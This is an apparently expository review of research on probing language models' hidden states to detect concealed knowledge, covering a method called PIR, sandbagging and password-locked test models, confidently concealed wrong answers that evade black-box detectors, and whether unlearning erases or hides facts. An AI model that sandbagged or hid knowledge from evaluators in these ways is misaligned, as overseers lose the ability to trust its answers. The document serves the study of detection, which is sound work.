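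The truth and a model's judgement differ when the model is mistaken. For example, a third model, the misinformed model, might have been trained on text that often called Sydney the capital of Australia, and answer "Sydney" in every honest run. A probe of this model's judgement would pick Sydney, while a probe of the truth would pick Canberra if the hidden states contained enough information to identify it.

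### When a model misjudges its own answers

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected many such disagreements. Four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film role. Each model answered each question eight times, with some randomness. Lu kept the questions that a model got right at least once and wrong at least once, and picked one right and one wrong answer to each.

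Lu then asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the model gave either "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 0.7 both times. This produced four groups of answers:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. Writing μ for a group's average hidden state, a direction from the cases where correctness and judgement agree is

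W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

Lu splits this into a part for self-judgement and a part for correctness:

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta compares endorsed answers with rejected ones among equally correct answers. W_truth compares right answers with wrong ones among answers the model judged the same way. The two add up to W_mix.

A small invented example shows how W_mix can mislead. Let the first number in a hidden state be 1 for a right answer and the second be 2 for an endorsed one, with both 0 otherwise. W_mix is then (1, 2), and the scores are:

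| Answer | Hidden state | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Right but rejected | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Wrong but endorsed | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Wrong and rejected | (0, 0) | 0 |

This direction separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, 5 against 0, when the model judges its answers correctly. If the model misjudges them, the wrong answer scores higher, because the model's endorsement of an answer changes the hidden state more than the answer's correctness does.

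In the test closest to PIR, Lu fitted the direction without using the model's judgements, by averaging the difference between the right and the wrong answer to each question. This is PIR's formula with a single distractor. Lu fitted the direction on one subject, then used it on the other to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed against right answers that it rejected. In all eight tests, the wrong answers usually ranked higher, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874, whereas a probe of the truth would have scored below 0.5.

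The two separate directions gave these AUCs on the same kind of conflict, again after fitting on one subject and testing on the other:

| Model | W_meta for judgement, maths to films | W_meta for judgement, films to maths | W_truth for correctness, maths to films | W_truth for correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
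| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The values in the last two columns are all below 0.5, so even the direction meant to isolate correctness tended to favour wrong answers that the model endorsed. This may be because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how confident the model is. If the model is more confident in the right answers it endorses than in the wrong ones, subtracting wrong from right still leaves some difference in judgement.

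W_truth did contain some information about correctness. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four groups, W_truth's scores rose with both correctness and endorsement, but they rose more with endorsement in every test. Within a single subject, W_truth predicted correctness better than chance in one of eight cases, Llama on maths, where its AUC was 0.693.

The pattern also held when Lu applied the directions to MMLU, one of Dingeto's question sets, and to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Differences in answer length or probability didn't explain the results on maths and films.

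The evidence applies to PIR only by analogy, though, because Lu read hidden states at the end of an answer, while PIR reads them at options in a list. The sample also leaves out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, so it doesn't show how common these conflicts are.

Self-judgement is also a rough measure of belief. In Lu's sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75 percent of its wrong maths answers, while Llama rejected two thirds of its right answers about films. Some of that may reflect a general bias towards saying yes or no.

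### Why an evaluator would want the model's judgement

Tracking the model's judgement is an advantage for detecting concealment. If PIR tracked the truth, its recognised answer for the misinformed model would be Canberra. The model's honest answer, "Sydney", would get a high divergence score, and the evaluator would suspect concealment when the model was only mistaken. If PIR tracks the model's judgement, the recognised answer is Sydney and the divergence score is zero.

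Lu's finding therefore supports using PIR to test what a model believes, but counts against using it to determine what is true. Applied to a medical model's answers, PIR would show which ones the model judges correct, including any it misjudges. Recognition accuracy can measure knowledge only because the evaluator already knows the correct answers.

A model with a false belief can lie without concealing knowledge. If an evaluator told the misinformed model to answer wrongly, it might output "Canberra", which is correct but contradicts its own judgement. A test for lying would have to count this answer, but Dingeto's definition wouldn't count it as concealment, because the model never knew the correct answer. Excluding it is reasonable in a test for dangerous knowledge, since a false belief about a laboratory procedure isn't a capability.

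### The missing experiment

Dingeto did not test PIR separately on wrong answers that a model confidently believes. His unknown group mixes them with guesses, so PIR may have low accuracy there either because it follows the model's mistaken judgement or because it finds no clear signal.

Von Klinski and colleagues come close to such a test. They define a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. But they discarded every question where that answer was false, so default belief and truth always agreed in their data too.

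A researcher could run the missing test on questions where a model, in the honest condition, chooses the same wrong option in all four rotations. A model guessing at random would do this on about 1.2 percent of questions, since 3 × (1/4)^4 ≈ 0.012. Rewording each question would help rule out wrong answers caused by its phrasing.

The researcher would fit the recognition direction on ordinary known questions, then tell the model to answer the selected questions against what it believes. After dropping cases where this produces the correct answer, each of the four options has a different role. If the misinformed model now outputs "Melbourne", the possible results are:

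| PIR picks | Role of this option | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The true answer | PIR tracks the truth |
| Sydney | The model's honest answer | PIR tracks the model's judgement |
| Melbourne | The answer under instruction | PIR tracks the output |
| Perth | None | PIR finds no clear signal |

If PIR picked the model's honest answer on 60 out of 100 such questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

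Researchers can also train false beliefs into a model, though the model may learn only to produce the words. To check for this, Cooney and colleagues tested whether a trained belief affected other tasks. One of their models, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Similarly, a model that really believed Sydney was Australia's capital should be more likely to place foreign embassies there.

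Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity. Showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases around lies they can detect in some setting. Taking false beliefs from honest runs mostly avoids this problem, because the model has no reason to hide its beliefs in those runs.

### Would another model's hidden states work as well?

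Even if PIR picked Sydney for the misinformed model, it might not be reading anything specific to that model, because many language models learned from similar text and may tend toward the same wrong answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied the related question of whether a model's own hidden states predict whether it will answer correctly better than another model's do. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each question, they took the hidden state at the last token, before the model answered, and trained a linear probe to predict whether a chosen model would answer correctly. They compared probes that used that model's own hidden states with probes that used another model's for the same question.

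On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they may be more informative in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems, so a signal that one would succeed usually predicted success for the other too. So they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probe that used the model's own hidden states now did better for every model and question set, but in maths it still had no advantage.

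The factual advantage was about 5 percent, measured as a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

(AUC_own − AUC_outside) / (1 − AUC_outside)

The gain is small in actual AUC. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a larger fourth model, the biggest average gain for the original three was 0.034, from about 0.50 to 0.53, so both probes were close to guessing on these questions. Some of the gain may also come from the outside probe picking up signals of the other model's success, which are misleading on every question in this subset.

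These results are only indirectly relevant to PIR, because the probes predict success from the question alone, while PIR compares options. A sign that a question is easy should affect all four options about equally, so it wouldn't help PIR choose between them. But another model might recognise the same correct option.

The matching control for PIR would therefore use a second model of similar size. The evaluator would fit a recognition direction on the second model's own known questions, then check whether the second model's hidden states also identify the answers that the first model is concealing. They often will, because the second model has learned many of the same answers.

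Suppose the first model is concealing 600 answers, and the second model knows 500 of them. Suppose also that PIR picks the correct option for 85 percent of the questions a model knows and 30 percent of those it doesn't. The expected accuracies are:

| Questions | First model's hidden states | Second model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The 500 that both models know | 0.85 | 0.85 |
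| The 100 that only the first model knows | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The overall gap is nine points, but on the last 100 questions it is 55. If PIR did just as well on those 100 using the second model's hidden states, it would probably be using something in the text. The evaluator should also check questions that only the second model knows, where the result should be reversed. Pairs of models that confidently give different answers to the same question would be even better, because PIR should pick a different option for each model even though the text is identical.

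Dingeto's unlearning test is a partial version of this control. The questions stayed the same while further training changed the model, and recognition accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The wording of the options alone can't explain that drop.

### The objection that probes find whatever stands out

Doubt about what these probes measure predates PIR. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* describes a method that pairs each question with two opposite answers and looks for a probe whose probabilities for them, p⁺ and p⁻, sum to 1 and are each close to 0 or 1, as they should be if the probe tracks a confident belief. The method often worked with very few examples, which suggested that truth is a prominent feature of hidden states.

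*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, and each is exactly 0 or 1, so the probe fits perfectly even if the property has nothing to do with the answer.

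This has happened in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues had a model read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Methods that don't use labels, including one based on principal components, tended to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the researchers instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods detected Alice's opinion.

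Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that training a probe on labelled statements doesn't ensure that it reads the truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, so a probe might learn "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" instead of "true". Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five out of six probes did worse than chance.

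Dingeto replies that PIR compares options within one question, so it reads which option the model treats as correct rather than the most prominent feature of the text. This comparison does remove anything that affects all the options equally. However, the principal-component method that Farquhar and colleagues tested also compared two versions of the same question, and it still detected a word added to the end of both. The word must have affected the two versions differently, so comparing options within a question is not enough protection on its own.

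The labels give ordinary PIR better protection against effects unrelated to correctness. If an evaluator added "Banana" or "Shed" at random, any such effect would tend to average out over many known questions. The label-free version of PIR lacks this safeguard when it computes its components.

The labels and the comparison don't resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's objection. On most known questions, the correct option is probably also the one that textbooks give and experts accept, so a direction could track correctness, agreement with textbooks or acceptance by experts. Questions on which the model disagrees with the textbooks would help to separate these. An evaluator could also add "Alice thinks it is Perth" to the Canberra question and check whether the recognised answer changes to Perth.

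Farquhar and colleagues expected it to remain difficult to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by having models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the true answer and the character's false one after the same role-play prompt. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which involves asking the model whether it has just lied, had an AUC of only 0.328, meaning it usually scored the character's false answer as more truthful than the true one.

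Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, which scored 0.976. Its training examples included questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so it could not succeed by treating whatever answer the prompt demanded as true. PIR's direction comes only from honest runs, without such examples. PIR passed Dingeto's tests in which the model was told to answer wrongly, but the model wasn't asked to play a character with different beliefs. If a prompt told a model to play a student with mistaken ideas about virology, PIR might pick the student's answer instead of the one the model would give as an ordinary assistant.

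## How does this differ from reading the model's answers and probabilities?

PIR needs access to a model's hidden states, so it is only worth using if it finds something the outputs don't show. The outputs can show much more than the model's answer. Before the model answers "Sydney", it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who can see those probabilities or ask further questions has several ways to look for "Canberra".

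### Four ways to read the output

The simplest method is to read the model's stated answer. This shows only which answer came first, so a model that ranked Canberra a close second looks the same as one that gave it no weight.

A second reading is the probability of each answer. If an answer a consists of several tokens, its probability given the question q is the product of the tokens' probabilities:

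P(a given q) = P(a₁ given q) × P(a₂ given q and a₁) × …

Each extra token can only lower this product, so long answers tend to score badly. A common correction is to take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the product is 0.01 and the corrected score is √0.01 = 0.1. Neither score adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. A model might split its probability between "NYC" and "New York City", so that each scores lower than a wrong answer with only one common name.

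The evaluator can also show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is correct. The score, called P(True), is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect". Because this tests recognition, the score can be high for an answer the model would almost never produce by itself. But some models judge too many answers correct, and Lu found that these include many of the models' own wrong answers.

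Finally, the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. This works without access to probabilities, and the evaluator can group different wordings of the same answer. But it can't find an answer that never comes up, and a model that repeats the same mistake looks certain. When Gekhman and colleagues took the most common of 1,000 sampled answers, it was correct for 22.0 percent of questions on average, only slightly better than the 21.2 percent for a single answer built from the likeliest token at each step.

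These readings can disagree about the same wrong answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models factual questions and examined their wrong answers. Some were near misses, where the model picked the right option when given a list. Rana tried two output readings to tell near misses from real gaps in knowledge. The model's confidence in its own reply had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. The right answer's rank among the output probabilities reached 0.77 to 0.82, about as good as a reading from the hidden states (0.75 to 0.82), so the outputs did contain information that the confidence measure missed.

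All four readings depend on the model's outputs, which training can change. A developer who trains the locked model to answer "Sydney" may also make it reject "Canberra" when asked to check that answer. If the training doesn't carry over to the checking question, P(True) would expose the lock with little computation, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether it will carry over. The models that Taylor and colleagues found hardest to catch had learned to copy a weaker model's probabilities, so even the full set of probabilities may hide what a model knows.

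### When the ranking is right and the answer is wrong

A model can give useless answers even when its output probabilities contain most of the information an evaluator wants. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

The researchers then looked at the margin, which is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model answers YES to all four, but a cut-off of 4.5 would classify them all correctly.

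The margins were positive on all 1,200 trials, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but they were usually higher for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887). Moving only the cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4 percent), mostly because the examples moved the margins back towards zero.

A probe on the hidden states still did better, with an AUC of 0.964. But its advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.010 in a model with four billion parameters and 0.008 in one with eight billion. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the "hidden knowledge" in their experiment was already in the output probabilities.

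This is a serious challenge to anyone who compares a probe only with a model's stated answers. The challenge is weaker in the task where an ant walks around a grid. On short walks, the probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587, a much bigger gap. Moving the cut-off also can't fix a reversed ranking. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the four-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked nearly all pairs in the wrong order. Reversing the margin would have given an AUC of 0.97, but an evaluator would have had to know to do so.

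### Scoring the inside and the outside in the same way

A fair comparison needs one definition of knowledge that works for hidden states and for outputs. Gekhman and colleagues supply one. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

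The score can come from the output probabilities, from P(True) or from a probe. They define hidden knowledge as K being higher for a score computed from the model's internal states than for any score computed from its outputs.

A real example from their study shows how this works. The question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

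| Answer | Probability | Length-corrected | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

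Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" scores above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The length correction lowers K slightly, because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo". P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a high score, but "BMW Group" gets the same one, and ties don't count toward K. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

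The probe's scores are less impressive than its ranking. All of them are below 0.5, so a yes-or-no cutoff at that value would have rejected every answer, and "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" by only 0.015. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so a probe that merely gave higher scores to answers with repeated words would have got 8/8 too.

The averages are better evidence than this one case. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to a question's candidates whenever the 1,000 samples lacked it. The probe had a higher average K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question (spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers). P(True) was always the best output score, and the probe's average K was higher by 40 percent on average (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

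A badly placed cut-off can't explain this result, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. So the difference is in the ranking, which was the smaller part of the problem in Villuri and colleagues' main experiment.

But the comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, but did not train the output scores. The wrong candidates also came from the model's own samples, so they were fairly likely outputs, while the model had failed to produce the added correct answers in 1,000 tries. Plain probability was therefore almost bound to do badly on questions where a correct answer had been added. P(True) is less affected by this problem, so it is the more informative comparison. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but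 the study tried only three, and a better one might narrow the gap.

Comparing answers to the same question prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states added little to predictions of which questions a model would get right, once the baseline included question difficulty. The hidden states could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is the kind of comparison PIR makes.

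### A gap without anything to hide

Nobody had trained Gekhman and colleagues' models to conceal answers, and the prompt for two of the three told the model to try its best. The models still gave wrong answers that a probe of their hidden states ranked below correct ones. This mismatch doesn't prove that a model intends to hide the correct answer, or even that training taught it to withhold the answer, since ordinary failures of recall produce the same pattern.

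The size of this ordinary gap depends heavily on the questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a probe to predict the correct option and compared its accuracy with the model's own. The differences, in percentage points, include:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
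| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age stereotypes | +9.3 | +29.3 |

On MMLU and ARC, two of the datasets Dingeto used, the probe revealed hardly anything that the model's answers didn't show. On TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the model's answers.

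Park and colleagues suspect that models give definite answers too readily. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half the BBQ questions, but Llama chose it in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. Some of that difference may come from the probe's training, since a probe fitted on this set could learn from the labeled answers that "undetermined" is often right and so correct the model's tendency to avoid it.

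A gap found with PIR is therefore more suspicious on some tests than on others. If an honest model of the same kind shows almost no gap on MMLU, a large gap in the model being tested needs an explanation. The same gap on questions about popular misconceptions might be normal. Park and colleagues' figures can't serve as PIR's baseline, because they read the hidden state just before the answer, whereas PIR reads the options. An evaluator would have to use PIR to measure the ordinary gap in an honest model on the same questions.

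### Attention heads that pick an option

Between reading the question and producing an output, a model has to compare the options. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) located part of this step in particular attention heads. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a short list of numbers called a query for the current token, and another list called a key for each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more information the head takes from that earlier token.

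The query-key score of option i is one such dot product:

S_i = q_N · k_i

Here q_N is the query at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and k_i is the key at the line break after option i. Models normally rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. Tulchinskii and colleagues calculate the score before this rotation, so that an option's distance from the end of the prompt doesn't affect the score. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer.

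The study covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each set of questions, it used 5 percent of the questions to find the best head and the rest to measure that head's accuracy. The best heads were in the middle layers, mostly layers 12 to 21 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Several worked well across all four real question sets.

A single head could be far more accurate than the whole model. In one version of Llama-3-8B, a head was 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. The largest gain was 49.8 points, on a set of dialogues, where Llama-3.1-70B answered 18.9 percent of questions correctly and one of its heads 68.7 percent. Each question had six options, so the model did only slightly better than the 16.7 percent expected from guessing. On MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, the difference ranged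 from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.6 across eight Llama models.

Much of this gain is also available from the outputs. An evaluator can estimate a model's preference for certain letters from other questions and subtract it. For Llama-3.1-8B, with no worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies in percent were:

| Question set | Model's own answers | Corrected for letter preference | Query-key score |
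|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |

The correction and the head are never more than 1.3 points apart. As in Villuri and colleagues' experiment, a simple adjustment to the outputs recovers most of what looked hidden. But the correction isn't dependable. On the older Llama-2-7B, it lowered the model's accuracy on all four sets, while the query-key score improved on that accuracy every time.

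Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these heads by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell almost to chance. The result was less clear in two models with further training, where removing the same number of randomly chosen heads sometimes lowered accuracy as much. The researchers suspect that other heads contribute to the choice in such models. Dingeto's main model had also been through further training, so the weaker result is more relevant to PIR.

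### Why PIR's signal might sit where it does

These heads could explain why PIR works best at the end of each option and in the middle layers. This is an inference, because Dingeto didn't look for such heads and Tulchinskii and colleagues didn't test models that were hiding answers.

A head computes its query and keys by multiplying hidden states by two fixed tables of numbers, W_q and W_k. The query-key score can therefore be rearranged:

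S_i = (W_q x_N) · (W_k x_i) = x_i · (W_kᵀ W_q x_N)

The part in the last brackets is a direction, and x_i is the hidden state at the end of option i. (Strictly, models rescale hidden states before this step.) So the head, like PIR, scores each option by the dot product of its hidden state with a direction. The head's direction depends on the prompt, whereas PIR uses one fixed direction, averaged over known questions.

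If a model picks its answer this way, earlier layers must already have marked the correct option in the hidden state at that option's end, because the head reads from there. The mark would have to be present by the middle layers. Once the model has copied the choice to the end of the prompt, it no longer needs the original mark, which would fit the fade that Dingeto saw in late layers. Wong and colleagues found a compatible order, in which each option's correctness is readable at the line break after it and the answer letter appears only later.

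An instruction to answer wrongly might then change which marks the attention heads attend to, or how later layers use the heads' output, without changing the marks on the options.

Setting the heads to zero could test this account. If it is right, PIR should barely change, because the marks come before the heads. But the change should weaken Dingeto's steering result, in which adding the recognition direction to a wrong option made the model choose that option more often. If steering still worked without the heads, the model would have to be using the direction by some other route.

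### PIR against black-box detectors

Picking out the correct option is one task, and flagging concealment is another. For the second, Dingeto compared PIR's divergence detector, which measures how far the recognised answer outscores the answer given, with a black-box detector that uses only the model's outputs and output probabilities. Both had to separate answers the model was concealing from answers it didn't know. The AUCs were:

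| Test model | PIR | Black-box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered sandbagger | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Outside password-locked model | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Outside circuit-broken model | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

PIR clearly leads on the first model, where the interval for the difference is 0.048 to 0.097. Its lead on the second is smaller, and Dingeto counts the third as a tie. Someone who saw results from only the two outside models might reasonably decide that hidden states weren't worth the extra trouble.

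The black-box detector did well on those two models because, according to Dingeto, they give their wrong answers with low confidence, which shows in the output probabilities. A model that gave its wrong answers confidently would lack this sign of concealment.

The case for PIR is stronger in the last column. The black-box detector's AUC of 0.845 means that it ranks a concealed answer below an unknown one in 15.5 percent of pairs. Adding PIR cuts this to 7.1 percent. On the circuit-broken model, the figure falls from 14.0 to 10.1 percent, even though PIR alone was no better than the black-box detector there. The two detectors must make different mistakes, since adding PIR wouldn't help if it failed on the same questions.

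None of these scores is close to perfect. The lowest, an AUC of 0.718, is for the model that Dingeto trained himself, even though PIR picked out most of that model's concealed answers. Detecting concealment is harder than picking out the concealed answer because the detector must also give low scores to questions the model can't answer. On those questions, noise in the hidden states can push one option above the answer the model gave.

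### When the wrong answer is confident

If a black-box detector relies on low confidence to detect concealment, it should perform poorly when the model is confident in its wrong answers. To test this, Dingeto instructed Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers deliberately, sorted those answers by the model's confidence in them, and compared them with the model's honest answers to the same questions.

The black-box detector's AUC fell from 0.99 on the least confident wrong answers to 0.68 on the most confident. PIR's detector stayed near 0.95 throughout.

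The reason is that the black-box detector used only the shape of the output probabilities, such as the highest probability, its lead over the next one and the entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With invented probabilities for the Australian question, the three cases might look like this:

| Case | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
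| Honest answer | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Hesitant concealment | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.85 |
| Confident concealment | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Hesitant concealment is easy to spot, because an honest model that knows the capital wouldn't spread its probability so widely. Confident concealment produces a probability distribution with the same shape as an honest answer's. The two differ only in which city gets the 0.97, and the detector can't determine which city is right.

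PIR's divergence score doesn't depend on that shape. The score is zero for the honest answer. For both concealed answers, it equals how much higher Canberra scores than Sydney along the recognition direction, no matter how confident the model is in "Sydney".

The 0.95 is not comparable with the AUCs of 0.718 to 0.892 in the previous test. Honest answers to known questions are an easy comparison group for PIR because they score exactly zero whenever PIR identifies the right option, whereas ignorant answers often score above zero by chance. The black-box detector never quite fell to 0.5, which is chance level, so the outputs still contained some evidence of even confident concealment. The test covers only one model following one kind of instruction.

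An evaluator usually needs to know whether a model that gives a wrong answer confidently is hiding the right one or is simply mistaken. The misinformed model's honest "Sydney", for example, could come with the same probabilities as the last row of the table. Checking whether PIR can distinguish the two cases would require repeating the test with confidently wrong answers from honest runs as the comparison group.

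## Can it tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge?

A PIR reading is silent when recognition accuracy is no higher than on questions the model never knew. Dingeto got silent or nearly silent readings after unlearning and treats them as evidence that the knowledge was erased rather than hidden. But after the same kinds of unlearning, other researchers find material in models' hidden states that the models were meant to forget, and a little further training often restores the answers.

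A developer may try to remove the fact about Canberra and find that PIR no longer picks that option. The fact may be gone from the model's weights, or the weights may still store it without affecting the hidden states PIR reads. Which is more likely depends partly on the unlearning method.

### Two ways to make a model forget

Dingeto tested two unlearning methods. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states. The developer supplies one collection of text on the subject to forget and another of ordinary text to preserve. Training pushes the hidden states for the first collection towards a random point and holds those for the second where they were. With the target that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives, the quantity that training reduces is

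L = |h_new(forget) − c × u|² + α × |h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)|²

Here h is a hidden state at one chosen layer, either before unlearning (old) or during it (new), and both terms are averages over many texts. The direction u is random but stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how far along u the target lies, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else.

RMU comes from the project that produced the WMDP questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes an early version that pushed hidden states towards those of a novice rather than towards a random point. Updating the weights of three neighbouring layers was enough, so most of the model did not change.

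Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on outputs instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones. If r is the probability of the unwanted answer now, divided by its probability before unlearning, then training reduces the average of

L = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

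where β is a positive setting. An older method, gradient ascent, simply reduces the log of the answer's probability. Suppose the model used to give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, and β is 1:

| Probability of "Canberra" | r | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | −2.53 | 0.19 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | −4.83 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold reduction in the answer's probability improves the gradient ascent objective by 2.3, however unlikely the answer already is, so training keeps changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way soon produced gibberish. The NPO objective improves by 1.20 with the first tenfold reduction and only 0.17 with the next, so training changes the weights less once the answer is unlikely.

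NPO's formula does not include hidden states, so training could meet its goal by changing only how the last layers turn hidden states into words. The fact about Canberra would then still be readable in earlier layers. RMU's formula is defined entirely on hidden states, so RMU should affect PIR more directly.

### What PIR found

These are Dingeto's recognition accuracies on WMDP questions, with intervals where he reports them:

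| Model and unlearning | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | WMDP | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.49) |
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU on cybersecurity only | Cybersecurity | not reported | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.45) |
| Same model | Biology | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.75) |
| Same model | Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.51 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | Biology | 0.85 | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
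| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | Biology | 0.85 | 0.38 (0.33 to 0.44) |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, RMU | Biology | 0.91 | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.52) |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, NPO | Biology | 0.91 | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.58) |

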